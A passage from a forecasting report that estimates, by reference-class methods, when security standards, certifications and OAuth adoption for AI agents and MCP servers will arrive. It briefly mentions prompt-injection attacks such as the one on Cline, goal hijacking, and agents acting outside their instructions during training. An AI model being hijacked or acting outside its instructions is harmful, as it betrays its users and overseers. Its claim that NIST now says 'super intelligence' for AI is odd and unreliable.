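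The strain on the programme probably delays useful records about agents more than it delays rules. Rules and numbering authorities (CNAs) already exist for coding errors in an MCP server, so an overloaded CNA might delay a number by weeks or months, rather than the years it took to change the rules for cloud services. A record without a standard product name may still not reach the people who use the server.

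For prompt injection, the main obstacle is disagreement about what should get a CVE number, and more staff would not resolve that. The surge in reports could still slow the discussion, because some of the people who must settle the question also handle reports as part of their jobs. Lisa Olson, for example, sits on the CVE board and manages security programmes at Microsoft. But the surge also gives the CVE programme a strong reason to automate its work and improve its records, which would help with agents too.

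### OWASP's lists and the first certifications

Guidance for developers can be published before there is agreement on what counts as a flaw. OWASP, the volunteer organisation behind the web Top Ten, released its first Top 10 for language-model applications in August 2023, with prompt injection first. In December 2025 it released a separate Top 10 for agents, which starts with attackers redirecting an agent's goal and also covers misuse of tools, abuse of permissions and failures that spread between agents.

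OWASP's list of agent risks is harder to turn into a product than its earlier list for language models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter that checks individual requests and responses for signs of attack. Its categories cover eight of the ten language-model risks but only six of the ten agent risks. The agent risks it misses include failures that spread between agents and weaknesses in a system's overall design, which a filter can't detect from a single exchange. A company that buys such a filter still has to decide what its agents may do and who checks them.

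Established certification bodies have begun to offer exams in AI security. In August 2025, ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security managers, launched a certification in managing AI security. Candidates must already hold either ISC2's CISSP or ISACA's own certification for security managers, so the new exam adds to an existing profession. CompTIA, which certifies technology workers earlier in their careers, launched an AI security exam in February 2026.

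ISACA's exam came two years after OWASP's first list, so guidance preceded certification, as it had in cloud and industrial security. Neither exam is specifically about agents, and the agent defences candidates would need to learn, such as MCP's access rules, are still changing. A 2025 certificate may show that its holder understands general risks, but not that they know how to configure an agent in late 2026.

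### A common vocabulary and channels for warnings

Examiners and CNAs need agreed names for attacks, and NIST has been trying to supply them. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft also describes defences and includes a glossary. Comments are due by 18 December.

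The draft builds on an earlier NIST series. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition already covered indirect prompt injection, in which the planted text reaches the model through a document or website, and malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent. Agreed names for attacks make reports easier to compare, as Maugeri did by matching CVEs to the 2025 edition. But a classification of attacks contains no requirements that a laboratory could test an agent against, so a product certification scheme would need another document that sets them.

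The draft refers to "SI systems". Since autumn 2026, NIST documents have used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The term covers AI in general, not only systems that outperform people. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, also uses the term. It gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions during training or evaluation.

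Security teams also need a way to warn one another about ongoing attacks. In several industries they use an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a members' organisation that collects and distributes such warnings. American banks have had one since 1999. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025, and Rootshell (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks called for one in January 2026.

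The US government has since set up a related group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information about flaws that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Separately, on 12 November a US task force was considering how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

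Neither effort is designed for attacks on agents. An attacker who hijacks a company's assistant through an email may not use AI at all, and may exploit a weakness that is already well known. The task force also doesn't include CISA, which has long worked with operators of critical infrastructure. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder to work with those operators.

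### Lags for numbers, guidance and certification

The table lists times measured from two events, the announcement of ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and the prompt-injection attack on Cline in February 2026. The two CVE entries are examples and may not be the first of their type.

| Event | Months from ChatGPT plugins | Months from the Cline attack |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for language-model applications, August 2023 | 4 | −30 |
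| CVE record for prompt injection in GitLab, February 2025 | 23 | −12 |
| CVE record for mcp-remote, July 2025 | 28 | −7 |
| ISACA's AI security certification, August 2025 | 29 | −6 |
| OWASP's list for agents, December 2025 | 33 | −2 |

The negative lags depend on which attack counts as the first. OWASP published its first list 11 months after the Twitter bot was hijacked in September 2022, but the Cline attack is a better starting point for measuring the response to serious harm.

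Every event in the table came from an organisation or process that existed before agents. OWASP started ten years after the web's release, but it published its language-model list only four months after plugins appeared. Its agent list took much longer, partly because few developers were building agents in 2023. Both lists were available before the attack on Cline but did not prevent it.

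## Estimating the delays still ahead for AI agents

AI agents got security guidance and access rules quickly because OWASP and OAuth already existed. But they still have no access standard from an independent standards body, and fewer than a third of live MCP servers used OAuth when researchers counted. The dates for the web, cloud, phones and industrial control systems give a rough idea of how long a standard and wider use of OAuth may take. The middle estimates for a standard fall between 2031 and 2035, depending on the counting method, but the ranges around them are very wide.

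### How reference-class forecasting works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story to show that the expert already had better evidence when he made his first guess but did not use it.

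Reference-class forecasting starts from that kind of evidence. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases comparable to the new one.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class varied.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is known about the new case.
4. Judge how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The less reliable the intuition, the further it should move.

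In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the publisher can tell 80% of the time which will sell better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they rescale the 80% to a reliability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the 8,000-copy gap between the publisher's forecast and the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

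Flyvbjerg applied the method to construction costs. Using data from 172 completed British road projects, he calculated that planners willing to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget should add 32% to their cost estimates. This report has only four technologies to draw on, and Flyvbjerg warns that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

### The lags so far

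The table lists, in years, the lags most relevant to agents. For agents, the deployment date is March 2023, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, and the first attack is the one on Cline in February 2026.

| Event | Web | Cloud | Phones | Industrial | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance community or list, from deployment | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3 | 23 | 0.4 |
| First access rules from a platform's owner, from deployment | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | No single owner | 2.0 |
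| Standard from an independent body, from deployment | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 34 | 3.7 so far |
| The same standard, from first matching attack | 6.3 | 1.5 | Unknown | 13 | 0.8 so far |

The company rules are SSL 2.0, Amazon's IAM, the iOS 6 permissions and MCP's OAuth rules. The independent standards are HTTPS, ISO/IEC 27017, PKCE and IEC 62443-3-3. One of the possible alternative choices changes the answer considerably, as shown below.

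### Calculating a range

Lags differ by multiples, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms. An ordinary average and spread would put the 80% range for a first guidance body at about −8 to 27 years, and a negative lag from deployment makes little sense here. With logarithms, the calculation goes like this:

1. The natural logarithms of 10.1, 2.7, 3 and 23 are 2.31, 0.99, 1.10 and 3.14.
2. Their mean, m, is 1.89. Converting back, exp(1.89) gives 6.6 years. This is the geometric mean, which serves as the middle estimate.
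3. Their standard deviation, s, is 1.03.
4. The range for a new case is exp(m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)), where n is the number of cases. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer cases. For an 80% range it is 1.64 with four cases and 1.28 with very many. The square root allows for error in the mean itself.
5. Here t·s·√(1 + 1/n) is 1.88, so the range runs from exp(0.01) to exp(3.77), or about 1 to 43 years.

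Existing guidance for agents provides a test of this range. OWASP published its list for language-model applications after 0.4 years, which is below the range. Its list for agents took 2.7 years, which is within the range. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) dates that list to 9 December 2025. The three company lags give a much narrower range, 2.8 to 6.7 years, and MCP's rules also came sooner than that. Agents were therefore early on the two events that have already happened.

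AI agents do not yet have an independent security standard. In four past cases, the lag before such a standard had a geometric mean of 12 years and an 80% range of 3.6 to 43 years. Counting from March 2023, the middle estimate for AI agents is late 2035.

Agents have already waited 3.7 years, so any forecast has to leave out the outcomes that time has excluded. If F(x) is the chance that a lag is at most x years, the chance that a wait already a years old ends by year b is

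(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)).

Attacks began 3.7 years ago, and by the end of 2028 that will be 5.8 years. Based on the four cases, the chance of a standard arriving within 3.7 years of the first attacks is 10%, and within 5.8 years it is 19%. Since no standard has arrived yet, the chance of one in the next two years is about 0.09/0.90, or 10%.

### Different cases and different start dates

The range depends heavily on a few choices:

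| Cases and start date | Middle estimate | 80% range | Middle date for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, from deployment | 12 years | 3.6 to 43 | 2035 |
| All four, with industrial systems counted from 1999 | 10 years | 6.5 to 15 | 2033 |
| Without industrial systems | 8.9 years | 7.3 to 11 | 2032 |
| The three with a dated matching attack, from that attack | 5 years | 0.5 to 54 | 2031 |

The year 1999 is when Modbus moved to ordinary networks.

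Three similar numbers don't justify the precision that makes the third row look like the best forecast. Kahneman and Tversky found that people are more confident with a little consistent data than with a lot of less consistent data. In the studies they cite, ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time typically missed it more than 25% of the time.

The range in this row is sensitive to which document counts as the cloud's standard. NIST's guide to cloud access control, SP 800-210, is as reasonable a choice as ISO/IEC 27017, but it came out 14.4 years after S3 opened, compared with 9.8 years for ISO/IEC 27017. Using it widens the range from 7.3–11 years to 5.2–20.

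Counting from the first attack also gives a negative lag to any safeguard released before that attack, such as Amazon's IAM. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the formula can't include these cases, and omitting them makes the typical wait look longer. The four standards in the table avoid this problem only because none of the three with a dated attack came before that attack.

### Cars and home devices

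The estimate can be checked against two more technologies, cars and internet-connected consumer devices. In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in cars, came out six years later, in August 2021. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords, and used them to knock large websites offline. The European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices, about four years later, in June 2020. Its first requirement is that devices must not share a default password.

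Both lags are close to the middle estimate of five years from first attack. This is weak support, because a range of 0.5 to 54 years would have included almost any result.

The start dates are also questionable. The driver of the Jeep was a journalist who had agreed to the test, so under the rule used for the other technologies, the test was a demonstration, not an attack. In 2010, a former employee of a Texas car dealership had already remotely disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a system meant for customers who fell behind on payments. For home devices, a worm called psyb0t was infecting routers by early 2009. Counting from these incidents, the standards for cars and home devices each took about 11 years.

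Adding the two technologies to the three with dated attacks gives five cases. Using the famous incidents, the middle estimate of the delay is 4.9 years, with a range of 1.3 to 19 years. Using the earlier incidents, the middle estimate is 6.8 years, with a range of 1.5 to 30 years. The extra cases narrow the range much more than they shift the middle estimate. For AI agents, the estimate based on the famous incidents gives a middle date of early 2031 for a security standard and about a one-in-four chance of one by the end of 2028.

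### Waits for adoption that have not ended

MCP already has published access rules, so the remaining delay is the time most servers will take to follow them. The next table shows how long past rules took, after publication, to reach a majority of devices, servers, addresses or page loads. RPKI is a system for checking internet routes, and DNSSEC is a system for signing domain-name records.

| Standard or control | Published | Years until majority use |
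|---|---|---|
| iOS 6 permissions | 2012 | Under 1 |
| Android 6 permissions | 2015 | About 2 |
| Amazon's IMDSv2 | 2019 | About 6 |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 12 |
| HTTPS | 2000 | 17 |
| Modbus/TCP Security | 2018 | 8 so far |
| DNP3 authentication | 2010 | 16 so far |
| DNSSEC, rewritten version | 2005 | 21 so far |

The median of the five finished waits is six years. That leaves out the three unfinished ones. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes them. Each time a wait ends, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end:

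- All eight waits lasted until the first ended. After the iOS, Android and Amazon waits ended, five of eight, or 62.5%, remained.
- Modbus/TCP Security has been waiting for eight years. It counts as a remaining case up to that age and then drops out, which leaves four.
- RPKI reached a majority at about 12 years, so three of those four remained. The share still waiting is 62.5% × 3/4 = 47%.

The share falls below half at 12 years, so the median wait is 12 years, twice the figure for finished waits alone.

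The three fastest cases were all controls that a platform's owner released on its own platform. None of the other five reached majority adoption in under 12 years. MCP resembles those five, because its maintainers can't update other people's servers. If most MCP servers used OAuth by the end of 2030, less than six years after the rules came out, that would be faster than any of the five.

The formula for the range could also include unfinished lags. Each would contribute the probability that a lag exceeds its present age, instead of an exact value, and a computer would find the m and s that best fit the finished and unfinished lags together. With eight cases of such different types, this would make the range look more precise without making it much more informative.

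### Objections to using these cases

The cases are not independent. OWASP produced guidance for both the web and phones, the IETF wrote both HTTPS and PKCE, and the same large companies sit on many of the committees. Treating the web and phones as a single case for guidance bodies, by averaging the logarithms of their delays, widens the 80% range from 1–43 years to 0.6–75 years. The ranges above, though already wide, are therefore probably too narrow.

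The cases also come only from technologies that eventually got standards. In Kahneman's story, the expert's most useful fact may have been that 40% of teams never finished, which a list of published curricula would not have shown. The original serial form of Modbus still has no security standard after 47 years, although its successor does. If one technology in five never gets a standard, every probability calculated from the successful ones should be a fifth lower. But the list of delays may also exaggerate how long standards usually take, because a technology that was secure from its first day would not appear on it.

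A harder objection is that there may be no right class of past cases to compare with AI agents. An MCP server is a web service, often runs in the cloud and follows an open protocol, and each description would put it in a class with different past cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a class as both "art and science". Kahneman and Tversky accept that some problems, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, are essentially unique. They also say that estimates of extreme outcomes are unreliable when data are sparse.

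This objection is strongest for prompt injection. The past cases show how long people take to agree on and adopt a known kind of protection, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore planted instructions. A complete fix therefore depends on a discovery, and the four technologies give us almost no basis for predicting when that will happen. The objection is weaker for access standards. Committees, companies and server owners still have to do much the same work as before, so the past lags are a reasonable starting point as long as nobody takes the ends of the ranges literally.

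### Reasons to expect shorter or longer waits

The best reason to expect a shorter wait for publication is that existing standards can be reused. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed best practices that apply OAuth and an existing IETF design for identifying programs, and defined no new protocol. An IETF working group had adopted the draft by September 2026. There are also few owners to persuade, since eight companies make up the top tier of the foundation that oversees MCP.

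Fast uptake gives companies a reason to agree on standards sooner, but it also creates more servers to change, which is the problem Bucknall and colleagues warn about.

However, MCP servers may be much easier to replace than industrial controllers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports four scans for public servers in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. If servers last only weeks, old ones barely slow the adoption of OAuth, because the share of all servers that use it soon matches the share among new ones. But the short-lived servers may mostly be experiments, while those that hold company records may stay online for years.

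Agents may also need more than the existing standards provide. Tang and Saadé recommend that an agent's permissions depend on how it behaves and that its owner be able to withdraw them at any time. A standard for that would take longer to develop than one that explains how to use OAuth. Developers replace the underlying models every few months, so a rule based on how today's models behave could be out of date before a committee publishes it.

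Personal computers show how long a weakness in the basic design can last. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* points out that any program on Windows 95 could change almost any file, and that closing off this access would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft instead moved its users to a different system, and the move continued into the 2000s. Secure operating system designs already existed in 1995, but AI agents have no such design to move to.

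Based on these arguments, a standard for agent access will probably be published fairly soon, but its adoption will probably take longer. There is no sensible way to estimate when prompt injection will be solved.

### What standards bodies and experts expect

People working on agent security have published more plans and priorities than dated forecasts. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the new charter of the group responsible for OAuth, expands the group's work to cover agents that act for users. It sets a December 2026 target for sending OAuth 2.1 to final review, but no date for the work on agents.

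Other efforts are at an earlier stage. In October, NIST was still publishing design principles (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). Forkast reports that participants in an IETF session voted 124 to 38 against the proposed scope of a new group on agent protocols, which covered agents' communication with each other, with tools and with people. Participants may still support forming a group, but the vote suggests that agreement on anything broad will be slow.

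For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, which shows that these leaders regarded the problem as unsolved. The ranking includes no dates, and some of the people who wrote the paper work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Second Thoughts quotes a Google security manager who expected prompt injection to be "with us for a while" but hoped that ordinary users would eventually not worry about it much.

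The IETF's usual pace provides the intuitive estimate in Kahneman and Tversky's third step. IETF documents in the 2018 sample took an average of three years and four months to go from first draft to publication. At that pace, a draft a group had adopted by September 2026 would come out around the start of 2030, 6.8 years after ChatGPT plugins.

Suppose that someone with this information could correctly predict, 75% of the time, which of two standards would come out first. The reliability is then 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the forecast should move halfway to the class average. Halfway between 6.8 and 12 years on a logarithmic scale is 9.2 years, or mid-2032. The same correction to the five-case estimate measured from the first attack gives mid-2030.

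The extra information narrows the range only slightly. By Kahneman and Tversky's formula, when the reliability is r, the new range is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the original. With r = 0.5, the range of logarithms shrinks by about 13%.

### Five predictions

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. They start from the calculations above and include adjustments that are matters of judgement.

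| Prediction | Deadline | What it measures | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IETF publishes OAuth 2.1 as an RFC | 31 December 2027 | Publication | 40% |
| The IETF publishes an RFC mainly about authentication or authorization for AI agents | 31 December 2028 | Publication | 30% |
| ISC2, ISACA, GIAC or CompTIA opens a security exam with "agent" or "agentic" in its name | 31 December 2028 | Certification | 45% |
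| A repeat of the MCP server scan finds OAuth on more than half of live servers | Scan in 2027 | Adoption | 20% |
| The same | Scan in 2030 | Adoption | 45% |

If the working group meets its December 2026 target for OAuth 2.1, and review and editing take the usual time of about seven months, the RFC would come out in mid-2027. But the group adopted the draft more than six years ago, in 2020, and could easily miss another date.

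Based on past lags, the chance of an RFC for agents is 10% counting from deployment and about 25% counting from the first attack. A working group already has a draft that relies on existing standards, which justifies a slightly higher estimate. Any RFC mainly about agent access counts, whether it sets requirements or only recommends practices.

The estimated chance that a separate exam on AI agent security appears within three years of OWASP publishing its list for agents is slightly below even. The first cloud security exam and ISACA's AI security certification each followed the relevant guidance within about two years, while the full cloud certification and the industrial one took at least six. These precedents suggest roughly even odds, but the estimate is a little lower because a certification body could add questions about agents to an existing AI exam instead.

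Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30.45% of MCP servers in a study published in May 2026. Padilla, who ran his scans in July, reported that 91.8% of the 414 servers whose behaviour he could test lacked it, which leaves 8.2% with it. The studies used different methods, and OAuth use almost certainly did not collapse between them. Padilla drew his servers from eleven sources, while Zhou and colleagues used two search engines. Servers that anyone can access are also easier to test, so they were probably overrepresented among Padilla's 414.

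A fair repeat would follow Zhou and colleagues' procedure. They searched FOFA and Shodan and found 28,715 candidates after removing duplicate address and port pairs, and 7,973 of these passed their test for a live server. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers that passed by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server. With nearly 8,000 servers, chance alone would move the OAuth share by only about one percentage point, so a larger change would reflect either real adoption or a different method.

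A repeat of the scan should also recognise servers that use the July 2026 version of MCP, which removed the opening handshake the original test relied on. An identical scan could miss these servers and make adoption look slower than it is. If nobody carries out a comparable scan in one of the two years, the prediction for that year is void.

The estimate for 2027 is 20% because adoption could grow rapidly from the current 30%, but a rise of 20 points in about a year and a half would be unusual without a new default or mandate. By the end of 2030, the rules will be 5.8 years old. Only two of the eight past waits for adoption had clearly ended by that age, and in both cases the platform's owner had released the new control. The estimate for 2030 is higher than two in eight because MCP is already at 30% and its servers change quickly.

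A new default would raise the 2030 estimate more than a new document would. If the official software kits for building MCP servers required a login unless the developer turned it off, most new servers would probably require one within months. A reasonable estimate would then be about 65%, but not much higher, because many developers would choose a fixed key instead of OAuth, as 29% of servers did in 2026.
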